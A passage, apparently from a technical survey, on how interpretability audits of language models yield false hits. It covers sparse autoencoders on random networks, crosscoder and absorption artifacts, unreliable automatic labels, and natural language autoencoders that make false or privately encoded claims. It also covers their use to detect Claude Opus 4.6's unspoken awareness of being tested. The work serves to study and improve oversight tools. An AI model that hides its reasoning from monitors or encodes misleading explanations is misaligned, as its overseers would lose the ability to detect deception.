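Méloux and colleagues also argue that neither corrections for multiple tests nor comparisons with random networks solve a deeper problem: several explanations can fit the same network equally well. In their smallest example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The network can be explained as working through A, through B, or through both. If the researcher removes whatever the explanation leaves out, all three explanations predict every output correctly. More data will not separate them, because their equal fit is not due to chance. An intervention can separate them in this example. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which the explanation based on B alone cannot account for. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions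 would separate the explanations.

Different feature dictionaries can describe the same activations using different directions, just as a point on a map can be located exactly by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west. Training an SAE to use few active latents narrows the choice of directions, but the directions it learns need not be the model's own.

### Dictionaries for random Pythia models

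Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the dictionaries themselves. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activation had numbers, which makes about 262,000 for the largest model, and allowed 32 of them to be active per token. They did the same for four altered versions of each model:

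- one with every weight replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- one with random weights but the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model's actual starting point, before any training;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs, so that no word ever looks the same twice.

A language model labeled 100 latents from each dictionary, then used each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones overlap. Only the version with fresh noise for every token fell to near chance. Two measures of reconstruction, explained variance and the similarity between original and rebuilt activations, were also broadly alike for trained and random networks.

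The usual substitution test does not help here, because a random network predicts the next token so badly that replacing its activations with reconstructions cannot make its predictions much worse.

The latents from random networks are mostly word detectors. In layer 12 of a 6.9-billion-parameter network with random layers, one latent has a long label about adjectives of size and the things they describe, but in all three of its top examples it is active on the word "small". Another, from layer 20 of a fully random network, has a label about people or entities with authority over something, but it is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting firm called Stark Raving Solutions. The same process could easily give a random network a latent labelled "financial deception" that responds to the word "fraud".

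One of their measures does separate the networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t in its top examples, and computed the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to twenty words has an entropy of log 20. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while it stayed low in the random networks. High entropy alone is weak evidence of abstraction, because latents in the noise control also had high entropy and their labels predicted nothing. But the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had some latents that were active on many different words and still matched their labels. In the random networks, labels tended to fit worse when latents covered more words.

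The label scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models. They were relatively low for the random versions of the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This agrees with a 2023 comparison by Bricken and colleagues, which found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that an important difference between chess and language is that a rare word often stands for one concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

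Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the random networks' good scores. The first is that text is already sparse, because any passage contains only a few of the possible words, and a random network preserves this sparsity. If an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zero feature values and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = WDz + W × noise. The directions have changed, but the same sparse list z is still there for an SAE to find. The second explanation is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. In toy experiments, a small random network made both word vectors and Gaussian noise easier to describe with few active latents. Heap and colleagues found some support for each explanation but did not establish which one dominates.

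The noise control suggests that the label scores depend on the tokens. Even random embeddings produce good scores if each word always gets the same embedding, but the scores collapse if a word's embedding varies. Each layer of these models also adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so a trace of the original word can survive to the last layer. Training does not remove the tendency to track words, because the sparsity penalty itself can favour simple cues, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

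### Dictionaries with random parts

Another kind of blank control keeps the model intact and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, along with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen-decoder version fixes every latent's direction at its random starting value and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder version does the reverse, so a random projection determines when each latent is active. The soft-frozen-decoder version trains the directions but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

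The researchers scored these dictionaries on three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model wrote a label for a latent, and another used the label to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. For sparse probing, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well it alone could classify new examples. For causal editing, they changed latents for a word like "Paris" so that the model would place the city in Japan while still giving its language as French.

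One soft-frozen design scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
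| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is damaging because random directions achieve most of a trained dictionary's improvement over the 0.50 score expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since a few of its tens of thousands of latents will align with any given concept. An auditor who picks the latent that best separates lies from honest answers is also selecting from a large pool, so a respectable accuracy doesn't show that the dictionary has learned anything.

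The editing result is weaker than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues say in the abstract that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.73 against 0.72, but the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can still move considerably during training. A latent direction that starts at right angles to one of the model's features can turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6 and still satisfy the soft-frozen constraint. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match to a given feature would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature closely, but a partial match may be enough for editing. Consistent with this, trained SAEs were significantly better at editing in 20 of 24 comparisons with the fully frozen versions, but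 in none of the 6 with the soft-frozen ones.

At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, the trained and frozen dictionaries had similar editing scores, which mainly shows that none of them could edit much. The score averages how often the edit changes the targeted fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In those two places, the trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen dictionary for Llama scored 0.485 even though it had failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at chance.

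Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the right directions. A dictionary that lacks most of the true features will also make a screen miss things.

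The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike features in a language model. The paper therefore adds results from a larger artificial test with correlated and hierarchical features, introduced in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The score is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent. TopK scored 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active latents, and the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one.

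The paper's versions draw different conclusions from these experiments. The preprint abstract gives the recovery rate as 9%, without mentioning TopK, and concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 abstract specifies three of four designs and concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The text of the November 2026 revision is also milder, calling the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". Heap and colleagues similarly narrowed their claim. Their first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the ICLR 2026 version has a title about metrics. In both cases the experiments support the narrower claim.

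### Similar averages, different latents

Two dictionaries can have the same average score without containing the same kinds of latents. If a trained model's dictionary has 10,000 latents for abstract properties among 250,000 word detectors, a random sample of 100 will include about four of the abstract ones, which will barely affect the average. Heap and colleagues say that their results do not mean that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Latents that cover many words and still fit their labels are evidence that SAEs do learn something from these models.

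A latent from a network with random weights can still track something real. One that responds to "small", for example, does track that word. It is a false hit only for a stronger claim, such as that training has given the network a concept of size. An auditor who finds a latent that seems to track deception should therefore compare it with its nearest counterpart in a dictionary from a random copy of the network, matching the two by the tokens on which they are active. If the counterpart has nearly the same activations, the auditor doesn't need a learned concept to explain the original latent. If the random network has no such counterpart, the auditor can rule out this explanation, but the latent may still track something other than deception.

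Interventions can also have controls at the level of single latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of patching a chosen latent with that of patching random latents from the same dictionary. Its test case is a small network that forecasts the volatility of a stock-market fund, where the researchers know many of the quantities that ought to matter.

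Blank controls of this kind detect structure that exists without training. They are less useful for artifacts that arise when a dictionary represents a real feature badly, and researchers have developed more specific checks for those artifacts.

### Latents that only look new

An auditor who compares a model before and after fine-tuning would like a list of what is new. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, promise one. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Each latent i has a single activation fᵢ but two directions, dᵢ for the original model and dᵢ′ for the fine-tuned one, and the sparsity penalty is

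λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

If training shrinks dᵢ to zero, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the original model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is often wrong, for two reasons, to conclude from this that fine-tuning created the concept.

One artifact is shrinkage, which comes from the crosscoder's penalty on the length of its directions. Suppose a concept is present in a model with strength a, and the latent's activation is 1. Training sets the length w of the latent's direction for that model to minimise (a − w)² + λw, which gives w = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.3, a concept of strength 1 in the fine-tuned model gets a length of 0.85. If its strength in the original model is 0.1, its length there is zero, so a concept that was weak before fine-tuning looks absent.

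A crosscoder can also describe one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. The sparsity penalty adds the lengths of the two models' directions, so the total is the same whether the directions belong to one latent or two. The fine-tuned model's latent then appears in the list of new concepts.

Minder and colleagues call their check latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new latent, with activation f(x) and direction d′, and asks how much of it the original model contains. For any set of activations y(x), the multiple of the latent that fits best is

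β = Σₓ f(x) d′·y(x) / (‖d′‖² Σₓ f(x)²)

The researcher computes β for both models and divides the original model's value by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is new in the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that the original model already had it. Setting y to the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and setting it to the part that other latents reconstructed reveals a concept split in two.

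In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both faults badly affected a standard crosscoder. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch, regardless of the lengths of their directions. One shared latent now counts less toward the limit than two separate ones, and nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. This greatly reduced the false novelties. Some latents remained specific to the chat model, including several for refusals and one for false information, which are the kind of hits an audit looks for.

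### Absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs that have the feature it seems to track. In *A is for Absorption* (2025), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for latents that track the first letter of a word, because the right answer is easy to check. They found latents that seemed to mean "starts with S" but were inactive on particular words, such as "short". In what they call absorption, a latent for the word "short" represented the first letter instead, and its direction included a share of the "starts with S" direction.

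The sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions p and c, each of length 1, so the activation for "short" is p + c. A dictionary with a separate latent for each direction uses two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one latent pointing along p + c reconstructs the word equally well with a single activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The general "starts with S" latent can then stay inactive on "short" without making the reconstruction worse. A limit on the number of active latents creates the same incentive, since the combined latent replaces two. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem.

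Suppose a latent activates on deception in general but not in phishing emails, where a separate phishing latent activates instead. If the final model's answers discuss forged letters where the snapshot's answers discussed phishing, the deception latent's average activation rises, even though the amount of deception in the text is the same. The auditor gets a hit that recurs on fresh data, and the latent's label is correct for nearly all the examples she checks.

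The check for feature absorption is to train a probe on labelled examples of a concept and collect the cases where the probe detects the concept but the concept's latent is inactive. Absorption is the likely cause if another latent is active on those cases, its direction overlaps with the probe's, and ablating it removes the concept's effect. Comparison with a random network does not help find absorption. The probe needs labels, which are easy to get for a word's first letter but hard to get for deception.

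### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from the same model, changing only the seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 had a counterpart in a dictionary trained with a different seed. SAEs for other layers and models also learned different latents when the seed changed. SAEs with the older penalty on total activation were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

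Latent 731,204 might not have appeared if the training run had used a different seed. An auditor can check this by training a second dictionary with a new seed and looking for a matching latent, ideally by both direction and activation, since Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two latents can match on one and not the other.

A latent with no match in a dictionary trained with another seed may still be real. If a model has more features than a dictionary has room for, two dictionaries may each contain a different selection of real ones. A match doesn't prove that a latent is real either, because changing the seed changes only the starting point of training. Anything that comes from the text or the sparsity penalty can appear with every seed, including the word detectors that SAEs find in random networks, which come from the text. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen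 as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. On that view, a safety claim that depends on one particular latent should at least hold when the seed changes.

### Newer dictionary designs

Several designs are meant to reduce these faults, with mixed success. Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activations by itself. A small dictionary has no room for a separate latent for "short", so its general latent has to cover that word too, and absorption falls. But in the SynthSAEBench results that Korznikov and colleagues report, Matryoshka had the lowest recovery of true features of all four designs. One possible reason is that the inner dictionaries are deliberately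 small, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that a dictionary with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together.

Limiting the number of active latents removes most false novelties from crosscoders, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs with such a limit varied more from seed to seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely. They report a more optimistic result across seeds, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK SAEs with suitable settings. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, because the 0.80 averages over all matched pairs, while the 30% counts only pairs similar enough to pass as the same latent.

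Some of the measures used to compare designs are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the SAEBench measures by rescoring the same SAE with new seeds, checking the scores against artificial data with known features, and testing whether the measures could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two of the measures failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them.

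Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three frozen versions alongside it on the same data, preferably with several seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. The same routine would suit an audit that relies on an existing dictionary. The auditor could check whether a frozen dictionary also yields a latent that separates the deceptive scenarios from the honest ones before she labels a latent "deception" in her report.

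## Errors of automatic labels and explanations

A latent can pass every check on the dictionary and still be a false hit because its label is wrong. Suppose latent 731,204 appears with every seed, has no counterpart in a random network and matches a direction that the model uses. If it activates on accusations, the label "deception" is still wrong.

### How a language model writes a label

Most automatic labels come from pipelines like the one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). They ran a model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. They then asked it for a short description of the latent, at a cost of about $200 for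 a million labels.

The label depends heavily on which passages the labelling model is shown. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the strongest examples, the labels were often concise and accurate for those examples but did not fit the rest of the latent's activity. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much. Some latents have no simple description in terms of the input. For example, one Gemma 2 9B latent makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it follows no simple pattern.

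*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a bad label from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and their labels. The label described a latent as responding to web development instructions, but new passages written from that label did not activate the latent at all. It actually responds to code in the programming language Dart, and passages written from a label that named Dart activated it strongly.

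*DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing labelling failures, compares three separately generated labels for each latent and scores their agreement. It also draws its examples from four bands of activation strength. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct if the labelling models all read the same top passages, since passages about a perjured witness and a forged painting would suggest "deception" to any of them.

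### Apparent meanings that depend on the dataset

This problem predates SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed that a single BERT neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, and that combinations of neurons can mislead in the same way. A neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset, so a researcher who looks at only one dataset may confidently assign a label that another dataset would contradict.

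Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Roughly, a dataset's sentences form clumps of similar text, and different datasets have different clumps. The sentences furthest along any direction will probably come from one clump at the edge, so they will resemble each other. An auditor whose scenarios are all office emails has the same problem, and should look at a latent's top examples in several unrelated kinds of text before trusting its label.

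### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A good label should let someone who has never seen the latent predict where it is active. In practice, another language model makes the predictions, and researchers commonly score them in one of three ways.

- **Simulation:** the scoring model reads the label and a passage and predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
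- **Detection:** the scoring model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent.
- **Fuzzing:** the scoring model reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.

Differences between detection and fuzzing scores can be informative. Suppose a latent is active on the word "false", but only in accusations, and its label is "the word 'false'". The label identifies the right token, so it can score well on fuzzing. It scores worse on detection if the test includes ordinary uses of "false".

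The choice of test passages can matter more than the choice of score. Suppose latent 731,204 is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and its 50 strongest passages all involve deception. The full counts, which are invented, look like this:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage involves deception | 200 | 1,800 |
| Passage involves no deception | 800 | 97,200 |

The label "deception" fits 200 of the 1,000 passages that activate the latent, so its recall is 20%. It also fits 1,800 passages that don't activate it, so its precision is 200 out of 2,000, or 10%. Its accuracy is still 97.4%, because most passages involve no deception and don't activate the latent.

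Suppose a detection test uses the 50 strongest passages and 50 random inactive ones. The label is correct for all 50 strong passages and wrong for about one of the inactive ones, for a score of 99%. If the tester instead draws the 50 active passages at random from all 1,000, the label is correct for only about 10 of them, and the score drops to 59%.

Even the second test is a weak check on precision, because 50 random inactive passages contain only about one that involves deception. To test precision, the auditor has to look for passages that involve deception but leave the latent inactive, such as a story about a con man whom nobody accuses. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) notes that other researchers have formally described this bias towards recall and proposed using counterexamples chosen to expose it.

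### Tests of the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a neuron that responds to pets to show how a score can favour the wrong label. The six example pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three pictures that activate the neuron, and "dog" has perfect precision because both dogs activate it. A third score, intersection over union, divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

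Two sanity checks test whether a score for labels detects errors. The first randomly removes half of the inputs that a correct label covers, which makes the label too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall both times. Of 18 scores, only five passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

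Correlation passed only when the inputs were a uniform random sample. It failed the second check when half the inputs were chosen for their strong activations, as is usual in simulation scoring. In a separate test on neurons with known correct descriptions, ordinary correlation scored 0.88 for ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.66 with the usual sampling.

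Overly broad labels are hardest to detect for rarely active latents, which SAEs are trained to produce. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label covers all of those passages plus an equal number of inactive ones. The label's precision is only 50%, but a test with 50 random inactive passages will include a wrongly covered one only about one time in twenty, so the label will usually score the same as one that fits exactly.

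Label scores also contain a lot of chance variation. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

reliability = σ²(between latents) / (σ²(between latents) + σ²(within a latent))

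When only the random draw of examples changed, the reliability of detection was 0.18 for latents from Pythia-160M and 0.07 for those from Apertus-8B, while the reliability of simulation was about zero. For both methods, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. Fuzzing was somewhat more reliable across draws, but it was sensitive to mere rewording of the label.

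Reliability could be low partly because the sampled latents had similar true scores, but one draw is still not enough to rank them. Averaging k draws raises a reliability of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Detection would therefore need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. More draws would not reduce a bias that every draw shares, such as the bias towards broad labels.

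Average scores for a whole dictionary were much steadier, but they were not very informative about its design. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variance, less than the pipeline choices combined. Since dictionaries for random networks can also get high scores, a good average is weak evidence of the quality of either the dictionary or any single label in it.

### Accurate labels on unreliable latents

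Sometimes a label fits every example, but the latent fails to activate on other text of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the latent.

Tian and colleagues applied this to 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair tests, they mixed some of the failures with genuine examples and asked people to rate them blind. The raters called 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the genuine examples.

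The 6% figure may be too low for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and dropped those that were too rare or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This filtering may have favoured simple latents. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

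*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* mainly argues that an accurate label may also fit many other latents. If three of an auditor's top hundred latents are labelled "deception", they may respond to three different things, so she has to compare their activations before treating them as three confirmations of one finding.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that does without both the dictionary and the fixed labels. A natural language autoencoder writes a new explanation, several hundred tokens long, for each activation it receives. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

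1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z.
2. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only z and computes an estimate R(z) of the activation.

Training makes the average of ‖h − R(z)‖² as small as possible. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right:

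variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, training both halves of the autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of text snippets. This brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. The warm start also makes the explanations readable English, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

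### Why false statements can reconstruct well

The reconstruction objective does not measure whether an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the explanations. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor swaps them back before computing its estimate. Every reconstruction and score stays the same, but a human reader gets the opposite message. In symbols, if σ is the swap, R is the original reconstructor, and the new reconstructor is R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z)), then R′(σ(z)) = R(z) for any explanation z.

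A complete swap is unlikely after a warm start in plain English, but partial private codes occur. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial data whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the two halves came to rely on some false wording that an independently trained reconstructor could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in Anthropic's autoencoders, where paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained. Denamganaï found private conventions in one of two released autoencoders.

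A more ordinary explanation is that getting the general topic right is enough for a good score. Dingeto took explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, changed one specific claim at a time to something false, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words made it much worse, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the gist.

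A false claim can even help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an explanation that mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of Korean royal annals, although the text only concerned Korean historical records and never named that source. The title still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify a very large man.

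The objective can also fail to reward a true and informative statement. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) imagine four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess does not improve. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the explanation to clean up a noisy copy of the activation, and this objective rewards such statements. In three models, Flow-NLA slowed the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

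### How often the explanations are wrong about the text

Claims about the input are easy to check, because the auditor has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations from the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder into separate claims and compare each with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows an explanation that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that doesn't contain it.

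They also looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. When they ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Recurrence is the more practical guide, although it is better at catching random fabrications than artifacts. Neighbouring activations are similar and go through the same verbaliser, so a systematic error will recur too.

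When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, however, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. A claim could count as unsupported even if it correctly described what the model expected next. The explanations were still informative, since a reader model that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

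Denamganaï's experiments help reconcile these results. A judge model read an explanation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a lineup. Judges were good at recognising which conversation an explanation came from, but did badly when the alternatives were accounts of the same conversation with one or two claims altered. On a scale where 0% is guessing without evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the transcript itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. Safety questions are often like the harder task, since an auditor usually knows what a conversation was about and wants to know whether the model meant to mislead.

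### Fifty chances to flag a transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not put into words. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grader decide whether the explanation indicated awareness of a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 explanations was graded positive.

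That rule multiplies small errors. If the grader or the autoencoder wrongly produces a positive on 0.1% of tokens, and the errors are independent, the share of clean transcripts flagged is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. This agreement rate alone does not rule out false positives in most transcripts. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations and its errors were independent, 78% of ordinary transcripts would contain at least one false positive.

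A blank control is the better check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it flagged two of them (4%). If errors are independent across tokens, that corresponds to an error on about 0.08% of tokens. They treat this as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate of flagged transcripts could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%.

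Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. They are true hits for "this text is about testing" but probably false hits for "the model believes someone is testing it". Such errors are not independent, because the topic affects many tokens in the same transcript. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 0.1%, requiring two positives instead of one would cut false flags to about 0.1% of transcripts. But it would do little about a conversation whose topic produces positives throughout, and it would miss more cases where the model is only briefly aware of being tested.

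The measured rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's summary gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Random grader errors do not easily explain these differences. Differences in topic are a more serious alternative explanation, though rewriting the evaluation prompts to seem more realistic, while keeping the same tasks, tended to lower the rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

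### Starting from implausible explanations

Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the result depends on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B the same way, except that for one they told Claude to write false statements loosely related to each text. After the warm start, the normal autoencoder explained 61% of the variance and the other explained 33%. By the end of training, they explained 70% and 68%, but only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Denamganaï cites this result as evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct well even when its claims are false. Lek and colleagues point out that the plausibility of the normal autoencoder's claims also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%.

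The same researchers also tried a harmless bias, adding a sentence that called for the destruction of Carthage to every guess. Training removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. False statements that vary with the text do help, so training creates no pressure to remove them.

This matters most for claims that nobody can check against the text. If Claude, when reading a contrived scenario, tends to guess that a model would suspect a test, then "suspects a test" would be a useful marker of contrived scenarios, and the verbaliser could keep using it whether or not the model under study suspects one. Nobody has shown that this happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit the risk by using mostly ordinary text and few chat transcripts in the warm start. The robustness study also used one small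 model. Even for its normal autoencoder, claims were true much less often than for the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, although it explained more of the variance (70% compared with 61%).

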